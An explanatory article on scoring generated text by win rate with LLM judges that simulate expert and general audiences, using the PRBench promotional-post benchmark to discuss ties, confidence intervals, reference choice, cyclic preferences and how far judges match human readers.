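# Scoring generated text by win rate with AI judges that simulate expert and general audiences

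## What is a simulated-audience win rate?

A simulated-audience win rate is a score for machine-generated text. An evaluator pairs the text under test with a fixed text on the same subject and prompts a large language model to choose between them while simulating a particular kind of reader, such as a busy engineer or a curious person with no training in the field. The evaluator repeats this over many pairs. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chooses the tested text, and the same batch of texts can have a separate win rate for each kind of reader. Because no human readers take part, scoring is fast and cheap, but the result may not reflect what real readers would prefer.

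### One pair of posts

In *AutoPR*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 512 papers on artificial intelligence, each matched with a post that a person wrote to promote it on Twitter or RedNote, a Chinese social platform. One paper introduces REPA, a technique for training image-generating diffusion models. The human post opens by repeating "Representation matters" three times, then suggests that the field may have been training diffusion models the wrong way. The researchers also had a language model, Qwen-2.5-VL-32B, write a post about each paper. Its post on REPA begins by reporting that researchers at KAIST, a Korean university, and their collaborators have developed "a simple yet powerful technique" for improving image generation.

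Here the machine's post is the candidate, the generated text under evaluation, and the human post is the reference output, the fixed text it has to beat. (A reference output can also come from another model.) The evaluator pastes both into a prompt as Post A and Post B and sends the prompt to a second language model, the LLM judge. The prompt also contains an audience persona, lines about the reader that can have the judge either read *as* the audience or choose *for* it. For a professional audience, readers with training or working experience in the subject, the judge plays a busy engineer or data scientist scrolling a feed and picks the post that would more likely make it stop, read and click through to the paper. For a broad audience, interested readers without that training, the judge plays a first-rate science communicator choosing on behalf of enthusiasts.

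The judge picks one post, which completes one pairwise comparison. Chen and colleagues do not report the verdict on the REPA pair, but a single verdict would mean little because the quality of both human and machine posts can vary from paper to paper. Over all 512 papers, the Qwen model's posts won 87.0% of comparisons for the professional audience and 85.8% for the broad one. Yet the researchers prefer the human post in the REPA pair. They praise its hook and its sense of discovery, and describe the machine's version as little more than an announcement. The machine's post may have lost this comparison, or the judge, a larger model from the same Qwen family, may favor something that the researchers don't.

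Those two percentages are close, but win rates for the two audiences can differ widely. On a 128-paper subset of the benchmark, posts by OpenAI's GPT-4o won 28.1% of comparisons with human references when the judge simulated professionals, and 64.5% when it simulated the broad audience. The posts and references were the same in both cases, and only the judge's instructions differed.

### Why not count matching words?

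For about two decades, the usual automatic way to score generated text was to compare its words with those of a human-written reference. BLEU, a 2002 measure for machine translation, splits the candidate text into short runs of words called n-grams and computes the share that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for candidates that are too short. ROUGE, from 2004, is a family of similar measures for summaries. A popular one, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

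The REPA posts illustrate this problem. Their openings share little beyond the paper's own vocabulary ("REPA", "representation", "diffusion models"), so the machine's post would score very low against the human one, no matter how good it was. A copy of the human post with "the wrong way" changed to "the right way" would score close to perfect, even though it makes the opposite point.

In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) survey two decades of criticism of such metrics and attribute the problem to the fact that a handful of references cannot cover all the acceptable ways to write a text. Coverage gets worse as the task becomes more open-ended. They do see a use for overlap metrics in ranking translation systems, where the source sentence determines most of what the output should contain, but a promotional post has no such constraint.

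Measurements on freer tasks support this. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) compared overlap scores with human ratings for systems that turn structured data into sentences, and every correlation with quality or naturalness was below 0.2. In open-domain dialogue, where almost any reply might be reasonable, *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) found correlations of −0.71 and −0.88 for two versions of BLEU and −0.80 for ROUGE-L. These metrics were worse than having none, because the systems people liked more tended to score lower.

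A win rate still uses the human reference, but as a competitor to the candidate. Under BLEU, a candidate scores higher the more it resembles the reference, so a post much better than the human one loses points for each improvement. In a pairwise comparison, the candidate wins if the judge picks it over the reference, however much the two differ.

### Choosing between two texts and grading one

An evaluator could also ask the judge to grade each text on its own. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tool that supports both methods. For direct assessment, the user writes a criterion and a set of possible answers, such as yes and no or the points of a scale, and the judge assigns one answer to each text. For pairwise comparison, the user writes only the criterion, the judge compares the texts two at a time, and the tool ranks them by win rate. From experience with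 several hundred users at IBM, Ashktorab and colleagues report that people favoured direct assessment when they wanted more control and pairwise comparison when the task was more subjective.

That division makes sense. To grade the REPA post's opening at 3 or 4 out of 5, a judge needs a stable idea of what a 4 looks like and has to apply it the same way to the next 511 posts. It can decide which of two openings is more gripping without any scale. Comparison also picks up small differences that a coarse scale misses. If two posts both earn a 4, a judge can still consistently prefer one of them.

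However, a win rate has no fixed zero point. If both posts are very bad, one of them still wins, unless the prompt allows ties and the judge calls one. The percentage depends on both the candidate and its opponent. If better human posts replaced the current ones, the Qwen model's 87% would presumably fall, even though its own posts hadn't changed. A win rate also doesn't measure the margin of each win, so a candidate that is barely better every time would reach 100% with a perfectly discerning judge.

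IBM's tool compares every text with every other, so 20 texts require 190 comparisons. Comparing 20 candidates with a single reference output requires only 20, but every result then depends on that reference.

### Where the method comes from

Psychologists used pairwise comparison long before it was applied to generated text. In 1927 Louis Leon Thurstone wanted to measure qualities with no physical unit, such as how serious people think a crime is. He assumed that each item makes an impression that varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. People will then often disagree about which of two items is greater if the two are close on the underlying scale, but nearly everyone will choose the same one if they are far apart. Thurstone could therefore estimate the distance between two items from how often people chose one over the other, without asking anyone for a numerical rating.

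In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry worked out a simpler version. Give each item a positive strength $s$, and suppose that A beats B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}.$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, an item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 three times in four, on average. Fitting the model to a table of wins and losses gives an estimate of each item's strength, even if some pairs were never compared. Public leaderboards for language models have relied on this model to turn votes on different pairs into a ranking.

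Researchers who built text generators adopted side-by-side tests with human readers, at first mainly for translation. By 2020, a team at OpenAI was reporting how often people preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one the post's author had written. This measure is a win rate against a human reference output, with paid people instead of AI models as the judges.

Researchers began using language models as judges in 2023. AlpacaFarm, a research framework from Stanford, used prompted models in place of crowdworkers to choose between outputs, and flipped some of the verdicts at random to mimic disagreement among real crowdworkers. AlpacaEval turned the evaluation half of that project into a public leaderboard with 805 instructions, fixed reference outputs from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, was released with a test of how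 often GPT-4 agreed with human voters. On pairs where neither called a tie, they chose the same answer more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans did.

These results launched the method, but they are dated. Text-davinci-003 is no longer in service, and several generations of stronger models have followed the GPT-4 of early 2023. The agreement figure applies only to that judge on those questions, and it covers general chatbot answers judged without a particular reader in mind. The idea of giving the judge a character to play came from a separate method, Crowd Score, which in 2022 assigned personality profiles to a language model and had the resulting voters rate jokes. AutoPR's benchmark combines the two ideas by having the judge choose between each text and a fixed reference, with a separate win rate for each audience.

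### Three questions behind one percentage

Suppose the judge, simulating an engineer, picks the machine's post about REPA. Someone might conclude that the post is the better text, that engineers would prefer it, or that engineers would get more out of it. These claims about quality, preference and benefit each need different evidence.

A post's quality depends on whether it describes the paper correctly, covers what matters and reads well. A specialist could check both posts against the paper on these standards without any reader in mind. But "better" would still need a criterion, because a post can do well on one standard and poorly on another. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of machine summaries that found almost no correlation between the quality of the language and how much of the source's meaning the summary covered. Similarly, the Qwen model's posts won 87.0% of professional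 comparisons but scored only 55.9 out of 100 on a checklist of each paper's key facts, weighted by importance. These results don't contradict each other, since the human posts may have covered even less, but the 87% doesn't measure completeness.

An AI judge with an engineer persona predicts which of two posts engineers would choose, but finding out which they actually prefer requires showing both posts to engineers and counting their choices. The result also depends on the criterion readers are asked to use. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various technical fields compared original summaries of papers with a language model's simplified versions. They favoured the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements (79%) and for simplicity in 70. When the same readers were asked which version in the same pairs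 sounded more natural, they chose the simplified one in only 36 judgements (39%), chose the original in 14, and found no difference in 42.

A text benefits readers if it helps them afterwards, for example if the engineer can now explain what REPA does or decide correctly whether to try it. Measuring this requires testing people, because readers' own opinions are an unreliable substitute. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and others in which readers rated machine-written plain-language summaries as fluent but sometimes understood less from them. *Translating Legalese* (2023) measured understanding and opinion separately. Its 120 participants read summaries of US Supreme Court decisions, some written by legal professionals and some by GPT-4 at a seventh-grade reading level. They answered questions about the decisions and separate questions about how good or useful the summaries were.

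Readers can also understand one text better than another without finding it more interesting. *Know Your Audience* (2024) compared machine-written summaries at several levels of complexity. Among readers with the second-lowest familiarity with the topic, the simplest version scored 0.63 higher than the most complex on understanding, a statistically significant difference. The difference in interest was 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Even if a judge perfectly simulated which text those readers would find more interesting, its choice would reveal very little about which one they would understand better.

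Researchers have mostly evaluated the text itself rather than its effects on readers. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2015 count in which about 75% of published text-generation systems relied on evaluations of the text, by people or by metrics. Their informal look at later papers suggested a share of 90% or more. Testing what readers can do with a text takes longer, and each new task needs its own test.

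The prompts often mix the three questions. AutoPR's professional prompt calls for a gut reaction about which post the reader would click (preference). But its list of considerations also includes which post helps a professional grasp the innovation faster (benefit) and which appears more technically sound (apparent quality). The prompt for the broad audience has a science communicator choose the more effective post, but doesn't define whether an effective post is one that people share or one that they understand. The judge returns only A or B, so its answer doesn't show which consideration decided it.

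## How is a win rate computed, and how precise is it?

Suppose a judge compares a system's posts with human posts about the same 128 papers. The system's posts win 60 comparisons, lose 40 and tie 28. The usual formula counts a tie as half a win:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W + T/2}{W + T + L}$$

Here $W$, $T$ and $L$ are the numbers of wins, ties and losses. The win rate is 74/128, or 57.8%. Treating ties differently can give the same verdicts a very different score.

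| Treatment of the 28 ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 74/128 | 57.8% |
| Dropped | 60/100 | 60.0% |
| Counted as losses | 60/128 | 46.9% |
| Counted as wins | 88/128 | 68.8% |

Published scores use several of these conventions. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), human experts compared AI and human work on professional tasks. The 47.6% reported for Claude Opus 4.1 is the share of its outputs that won or tied. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) also counts ties as wins. This is the most generous of the four treatments to the candidate, although the paper calls it conservative because it gives no partial credit. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents by their task scores, counts a tie as a win for neither side. This has little effect on its results, because only 4 of 168 pairs of agents tied on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on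 the other.

If a tie counts as half a win, the two systems' scores add up to 100%, so 50% means they are evenly matched. If a tie counts as a full win, two equally good systems that tie a fifth of the time each score 60% against the other. Dropping ties keeps 50% as the score for evenly matched systems but can make a tiny lead look large. For example, 6 wins, 4 losses and 118 ties give a win rate of 60%.

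The AutoPR scores appear to count a tie as half a win, since no whole number of wins out of 512 rounds to 87.0%, but 445.5 does. Ties can occur even if the judge must pick A or B, because an evaluator can show each pair in both orders and record a tie when the judge picks a different output each time. *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for audio-video generation, does this. Its ranking of systems stayed the same whether the researchers kept or excluded these split decisions, and under three statistical treatments of ties.

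### The margin of error

A win rate on 128 papers is an estimate of how the system would do on all papers of that kind. Another 128 papers would give a somewhat different figure. If every verdict is a win or a loss, the standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the win rate and $n$ the number of pairs. For 60% on 128 pairs, this is $\sqrt{0.24/128}$, or about 4.3 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computes a 95% confidence interval by going 1.96 standard errors either way, which here gives 51.5% to 68.5%.

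That shortcut fails near the ends of the scale. A candidate that wins all of 20 comparisons has a standard error of zero, as if its true win rate were certainly 100%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many methods on simulated and real evaluation data and recommends the Wilson interval for a single win-or-loss rate on a small sample. *SFT-TA* (2025) gives it for win rates as

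$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 wins out of 20, and from about 51% to 68% for a 60% win rate on 128 pairs. In the second case, the system may be barely better than its reference or may beat it two times in three. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many pairs.

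Another popular method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the existing verdicts and measures how much the result varies. *C2-Faith* (2026) describes it as well suited to simple proportions. But in Arawjo's simulations with fewer than 100 items, bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow, which is a good reason to avoid them for small tests.

Ties reduce the variance because a score of one half is usually closer to the average than 0 or 1 is. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives the variance of a single comparison as $(W + T/4)/n - p^2$, which simplifies to $p(1-p) - t/4$, where $t$ is the share of ties. In the opening example, the 28 ties lower the standard error from 4.4 points to 3.8. Using the win-or-loss formula when there are ties makes the interval too wide. Miller found the same error, with other fractional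 scores, in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. A small standard error doesn't make a score informative, though, since a judge that tied every pair would give every candidate 50% with a standard error of zero.

### Why repeated calls are not new data

Calling the judge several times on the same pair adds no information if it gives the same answer each time. If an evaluator collects five identical verdicts on each of the 128 pairs, the standard error is still 4.3 points. Counting all 640 verdicts separately, with $n = 640$ in the formula, would incorrectly give 1.9 points.

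Miller separates the variation that comes from which items are in the test from the variation that comes from randomness in the answers to each item. More calls per item reduce only the randomness in the answers. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. A second call per item then cuts the total variance by a third, four calls cut it by half, and no number of calls can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller wrote about models answering questions, but the same algebra applies to judges' verdicts. The evaluator should average the calls for each pair, then compute the standard error from the 128 averages.

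Setting the judge's temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is, to zero removes the randomness but can increase the variation between items, which repeated calls can't reduce. A pair on which the judge would have favoured the candidate 55% of the time becomes a full win. In Miller's example, this triples the variation between items.

Reusing texts creates the same problem on a larger scale. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, formed 111,400 pairs from 480 responses, and warns that an ordinary confidence interval would overstate the precision because each response appears in many pairs. Related items also carry less information than independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error. An evaluator who tests several posts about each paper should likewise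 treat the paper as the unit. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

### Comparing two scores on the same papers

Suppose systems A and B each write one post per paper for the same 128 papers. A beats the human reference on 77 papers (60%) and B on 64 (50%). If we treat the results as separate samples, the difference is 10 percentage points with a 95% interval of about −2 to 22, so the systems might be equally good.

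But some human posts are easy for any system to beat, and others are hard. If the two systems tend to win on the same papers, that shared variation cancels out when the evaluator compares them paper by paper. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two systems' results. Suppose both systems win on 54 papers, both lose on 41, only A wins on 23, and only B wins on 10. The correlation is about 0.5, and the interval for the difference narrows to about 2 to 19 points. The same two win rates now show that A is ahead.

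McNemar's test uses only the 33 papers on which the systems had different results. If A and B were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of doing better on any one of those papers, and a split at least as uneven as 23 to 10 would occur about 3.5% of the time.

The same test applies when a judge scores the same posts for two audiences. The Qwen model's two AutoPR scores, 87.0% and 85.8%, differ by a net 6 papers out of 512. That would be fairly good evidence of a difference if only 6 verdicts changed between audiences, all in the same direction, but it could easily be chance if 40 changed and split 23 to 17. The percentages fit both cases, so a reader needs the verdicts for each paper. The difference between GPT-4o's scores, 28.1% and 64.5% on 128 papers, is clearer because it is more than six standard errors even if the two scores are treated as independent.

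Comparing many systems raises the risk of a false alarm. Six systems make 15 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, one of the 15 would quite likely look significant by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.3%. At that level, the difference between A and B would no longer be significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 shared questions and concludes that claims about how models rank are reliable only with both pairing and a correction for multiple tests. None of these methods accounts for the judge's errors, which require a check against human readers.

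### From win rates to strengths

In the Bradley-Terry model, where A beats B with probability $s_A/(s_A + s_B)$, dividing A's chance of winning by its chance of losing leaves the ratio of the two strengths. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln s_A - \ln s_B.$$

The left side is the log-odds of winning, which is 0 at 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 1.90 at 87%. A gain of one percentage point adds more log-odds the closer the win rate is to 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 90% to 99% adds 2.40. A perfect record has infinite log-odds. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) used an LLM judge to compare each paper's abstract with 30 machine-written versions and decide which made stronger claims. An abstract that won all 30 comparisons would have been given infinite strength, so the method included an assumption that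 extreme strengths are unlikely.

If A beats B three times in four and B beats C three times in four, the odds are three to one in each pair. The model multiplies them to get nine to one, so it predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. Software fits the model by finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. If every candidate is compared with the same reference, the model ranks them in the same order as their win rates, because each candidate's strength relative to the reference is the log-odds of its win rate. The model is useful when systems have faced different opponents.

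The basic model doesn't allow for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the common fix of counting a tie as half a win for each side, as well as two older extensions of the model. The Rao-Kupper model assumes that a judge can't tell two systems apart if their strengths differ by less than some threshold. The Davidson model adds a parameter for how often ties occur. In both, ties are more likely between closely matched systems.

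Like win rates, these strengths don't reflect the margin of each win. Sood accepts this loss of information because a judge's finer grades may not mean much. When GPT-4.1-nano graded 480 responses from 0 to 1, 61% of them received exactly 0.85. Its grades correlated only moderately (0.39) with GPT-5's, yet when it graded two responses differently, GPT-5 ranked them in the same order 73.6% of the time. These two figures are on different scales, so they don't prove that judges compare responses better than they grade them. GPT-5's grades also can't replace the judgments of human readers.

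### Weak and strong references

The strength of the reference affects both the win rates and the gaps between them. Suppose system X has strength 2 and system Y has strength 4, so that Y would beat X two times in three. The Bradley-Terry model predicts these scores against three references:

| Reference (strength) | X | Y | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.2) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 4.3 |
| Middling (3) | 40.0% | 57.1% | 17.1 |
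| Strong (40) | 4.8% | 9.1% | 4.3 |

Both systems' win rates approach 100% against a weak reference and zero against a strong one, and in both cases the difference between them nearly disappears. Standard errors also shrink near the ends of the scale, but proportionally less than the difference does. On 128 pairs, without pairing the two systems' results, the difference is 2.8 standard errors with the middling reference and only 1.4 with the weak or the strong one.

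*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a chatbot benchmark. It compared the rankings produced with each model as the reference to a ranking based on all possible match-ups. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, 5 of the 231 pairs of models changed order when the reference was the mid-ranking Gemma 3 27B, compared with 21 when it was o3, the strongest model, and 20 when it was the weak Llama 4 Maverick. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others ranked.

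This waste means that an evaluator needs more prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the reference. On average, 61% of prompts were informative with the best reference and 45% with o3. Suppose the better of two models wins 55% of the informative prompts. To detect that edge 80% of the time, an evaluator needs 617 informative prompts, or about 1,010 prompts in total with the best reference and 1,370 with o3. The benchmark has only 750. The choice of reference also affected how well the rankings matched human votes, about as much as the choice among the five judges tested and sometimes more.

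They advise comparing every pair when there are three models or fewer, and otherwise choosing a mid-strength reference after a small trial. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative references. Tests with a natural baseline are an exception. If the question is whether machine posts beat human ones, the human post is the right reference, even if it separates strong systems poorly. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing GDPval's human baseline with stronger models over time, which would keep scores from nearing the maximum but make them hard to compare with earlier ones.

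### When preferences form a cycle

All these rankings assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A judge can violate this even if it applies the same rule to every pair. Suppose three posts describe the same paper, and the judge picks whichever of two posts is better on at least two of three qualities.

| | Hook | Accuracy | Clarity |
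|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Post B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Post C | Worst | Middle | Best |

Post A beats post B on hook and clarity, B beats post C on hook and accuracy, and C beats A on accuracy and clarity. With A as the reference, C wins and B loses, so C ranks above B, although the judge prefers B to C in a direct comparison. Using B or C as the reference also ranks the other two posts in the opposite order to a direct comparison. An evaluator who uses only one reference won't see that the preferences form a cycle, because the other two posts are never compared with each other.

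Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for violations of transitivity on AlpacaEval's instructions. GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.0% of instructions when judging three models of clearly different quality, and on 8.5% when judging three closely matched ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was inconsistent on 21 to 23%. Most of these cases involved near-ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beat C. Without a tie category, GPT-4-Turbo's rate for the closely matched models fell to 2.9%. The order of the texts also played a large part. Of the 68 violations behind the 8.5% rate, 67 were on instructions where swapping the texts changed at least one preference.

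After averaging over all instructions, Xu and colleagues found no full cycles between models, but the win rates still weren't fully consistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If the win rates were consistent, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%. When each of 20 models served as the reference in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank. Some of the rank changes may be sampling error, since close competitors can swap places by chance. Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model brought the ranking closer to human votes, raising a rank correlation from 82.1% to 86.3% after a correction for length.

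Later work found cycles at similar rates in other kinds of text. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases with GPT-4o as the judge, 12.2% with Llama-4 and 15.3% with Gemini-2.5. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. On coherence, 0.8 to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, but a third to a half of the articles had at least one. The share of articles is higher because eight summaries make 56 triples, so even at a rate of 0.8%, about a third of articles would have a cycle by chance. For only one of the four judges, an algorithm that removed the cycles brought the ranking closer to human ratings than plain win rates did.

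To count cycles without checking every triple, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula that needs only the number of wins $w_i$ for each of $n$ texts, provided the judge has compared every pair without ties:

$$\text{cycles} = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}.$$

The count is 1 for the three posts above, which have one win each. A ranking with no cycles can still be unreliable, because a judge that picked a new order at random on every run would never produce a cycle. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also compare rankings from separate runs. When they had three models rank homeless people for housing and emergency patients for treatment, Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable from run to run.

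## How does one benchmark score the same text for professionals and for the public?

The AutoPR benchmark, which Chen and colleagues call PRBench, shows how much the choice of audience can change a score. (The Professional Reasoning Bench shares that name, as does *PRBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce results from physics papers.)

To build the benchmark, the researchers collected computer science papers that appeared on the preprint server arXiv between June 2024 and June 2025, along with posts that promoted them. They discarded posts that looked machine-written, sampled 512 pairs and checked by hand that each post promoted its paper. For smaller tests, they picked a core set of 128 papers of mixed difficulty, measured by how well open-source models had done on each.

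For posts without images, the overall score is the unweighted average of ten numbers, two of which are the audience win rates. Another comes from a third comparison, in which the judge decides which post suits the platform better. The judge also rates each post on its own, for example on its opening and on how many of the paper's key facts it covers. The average can hide a large difference between the audiences. On the core set, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-5-nano have almost the same overall score, 50.7 and 51.6, but the two audiences rank them in opposite orders.

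### The two prompts, criterion by criterion

The professional prompt lists five questions:

- Which post conveys the key innovation and its performance faster?
- Which appears more rigorous, professional and technically sound?
- Which makes a more compelling claim about performance, efficiency or a new capability?
- Which looks likely to deliver the essential "so what" in the least time?
- Which gives a stronger feeling that the link or the code is worth saving?

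Two of the five are about speed. None is about whether the post explains why the method works.

The broad prompt gives a producer for the YouTube channels Veritasium or 3Blue1Brown as an example of its science communicator, and has four criteria:

- Which post builds more intuition about the core idea, instead of just stating facts?
- Which is more likely to create excitement and wonder?
- Which is easier to understand without losing the essence of the science?
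- Which would a curious, non-expert audience share more widely?

The judge plays a professional in one prompt and an expert predicting what the public will like in the other, rather than a member of the public. The first prompt also calls for a gut reaction, while the second calls for an expert assessment of communication strategy. A gap between a post's two scores could therefore come from the audience, the criteria or the judge's change of stance. To isolate the effect of the audience, an evaluator would have to keep the rest of the prompt fixed.

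*KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of machine-written science news, uses a similar design, in which the judge acts as an expert science communicator and journal editor choosing for a general audience. But its judge also gets the paper's abstract to check the science against, while PRBench's pairwise prompts contain only the two posts. PRBench's judge can compare how rigorous the posts *sound*, but it can't detect that a post has turned a 5% improvement into a 50% one, and that post may win on its impact claim. Only the separate score for key facts would catch the error.

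### One ranking per audience

The judge, Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, compares each pair in both orders, and a split decision counts as a tie. As on the full set, a tie appears to count as half a win, since 98.05%, for example, is 125.5 out of 128. GPT-4.1's row appears to cover fewer papers than the rest, because its 84.00% for platform fit matches no whole or half number out of 128 but is exactly 42 out of 50.

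The table shows core-set results for seven of the 23 models under "direct prompting", where each model receives the first 80,000 characters of the paper and a one-sentence request for a promotional post. The last two columns are ratings of single posts, out of 100.

| Model | Professional win rate | Broad win rate | Key facts | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 64.5% | 30.7 | 72.9 |
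| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.1% | 84.0% | 45.1 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 88.7% | 47.4 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.6% | 52.0% | 57.9 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.2% | 61.7% | 61.8 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 83.2% | 50.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B | 88.7% | 87.5% | 59.9 | 70.9 |

GPT-5-nano scores 30 points higher than GPT-4o for professionals but 12.5 points lower for the broad audience. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best broad score of all 23 models but ranks 18th for professionals.

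The 12.5-point gap is only about two standard errors, so it could be a fluke of the 128 core papers. But the order also reverses on the full set of 512, where GPT-4o trails GPT-5-nano by 30.9% to 57.1% for professionals and leads by 59.8% to 50.3% for the broad audience. The full set includes the core papers, so this is not a separate test. If both sets of results use the same verdicts, we can subtract the core papers. On the remaining 384, GPT-4o trails by roughly 32% to 57% for professionals and leads by 58% to 50% for the broad audience. The reversal therefore looks real, at least for this judge.

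The last two columns suggest a cause. GPT-5-nano's posts contain many more of the paper's key facts, while GPT-4o's have much better openings. Across the 23 models, the professional win rate correlates at about 0.78 with the key-facts rating and only 0.24 with the rating for openings. For the broad win rate, the correlations are 0.41 and 0.86. This pattern fits the two lists of criteria, so the judge seems to follow its instructions. However, the same judge produced all of these numbers, so they show only that its verdicts as an "engineer" track its own key-facts ratings. Real engineers may weigh facts and openings differently.

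Twenty of the 23 models score higher with the broad audience than with professionals. This may be because the human posts they are compared with suit professionals more than enthusiasts. Those posts would then be easier to beat in the broad comparison, raising every model's score, so the gap alone doesn't show that language models write better for the public. Comparing two models for the same audience avoids this problem because both are judged against the same posts.

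The choice of criteria can also determine which model wins. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, warns that judge prompts that reward clarity, brevity and structure favour models like OpenAI's o3, and it recommends publishing a score for each criterion. PRBench publishes its criteria but not a score for each, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-4o lost with professionals because its posts seemed slow, vague or unimpressive.

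### What the human ratings validate

To choose a judge, Chen and colleagues had people rate the 512 human-written posts using the judge's rubrics, then compared those ratings with scores from four candidate models. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B matched the human ratings best overall, with correlations of 0.98 for key facts (on a sample of 135 checklist items), 0.73 for openings and 0.49 for visual appeal. The researchers conclude that language models can stand in for human evaluators, and they also use Qwen for the pairwise comparisons.

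Yet all nine validated measures are ratings of single posts, and no correlation is reported for the professional, broad or platform comparisons. A judge could recognise strong openings very well and still be wrong about which of two posts an engineer would click on, because that also depends on how much engineers care about openings.

The validation also includes no machine-written posts. If the judge gave every machine post an extra point for its polished style, the correlations on human posts would stay the same, but machine posts would win far more comparisons than they should. A test on human posts alone can't detect this kind of error, which is the kind that matters most when comparing machines with people.

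Evidence from similar tasks gives some reason to doubt AI judges. *Creativity Benchmark* found that the rank correlation between LLM judges and human panels was typically 0.35 or less, and that switching to another judge often reordered the models. It recommends using several judges from different companies, but PRBench's pairwise scores come from a single judge.

The researchers seem unsure how far to believe the win rates. On their project page, Chen and colleagues write that directly prompted models "still fall short" of human-written posts. But 22 of the 23 models beat the human posts more than half the time for the broad audience, and 15 do so for professionals. The researchers base their claim partly on a close reading of posts by Qwen-2.5-VL-32B, 42% of which lacked any device to engage the reader. Yet the benchmark rates that model's openings higher than the human ones, at an average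 of 69.7 against 45.9. The judge may be too generous to machine posts, or the flaws that the researchers found may not put readers off much.

### People and the judge on the same papers

One human study tests machine posts against human ones. It uses PRAgent, a system by Chen and colleagues in which several language-model agents summarise a paper, draft a post, choose figures and rewrite the result for the platform. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, PRAgent scored 99.22% on the core set with the simulated professionals, equivalent to 127 wins out of 128, and 100% with the simulated broad audience.

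Human annotators then compared PRAgent's posts with the human-written ones for the core papers. They preferred PRAgent's post in 64.8% of pairs and the human-written post in 11.7%, and rated the other 23.4% as ties. Those percentages fit 83 wins, 15 losses and 30 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 76.6%.

People agreed with the AI judge in preferring PRAgent's posts, but by a much smaller margin. The human verdicts give odds of about 3 to 1 in PRAgent's favour, compared with 127 to 1 from the simulated professionals. People preferred the human-written post for 15 papers. The broad-audience judge identified none of these, and the professional judge could have identified at most one.

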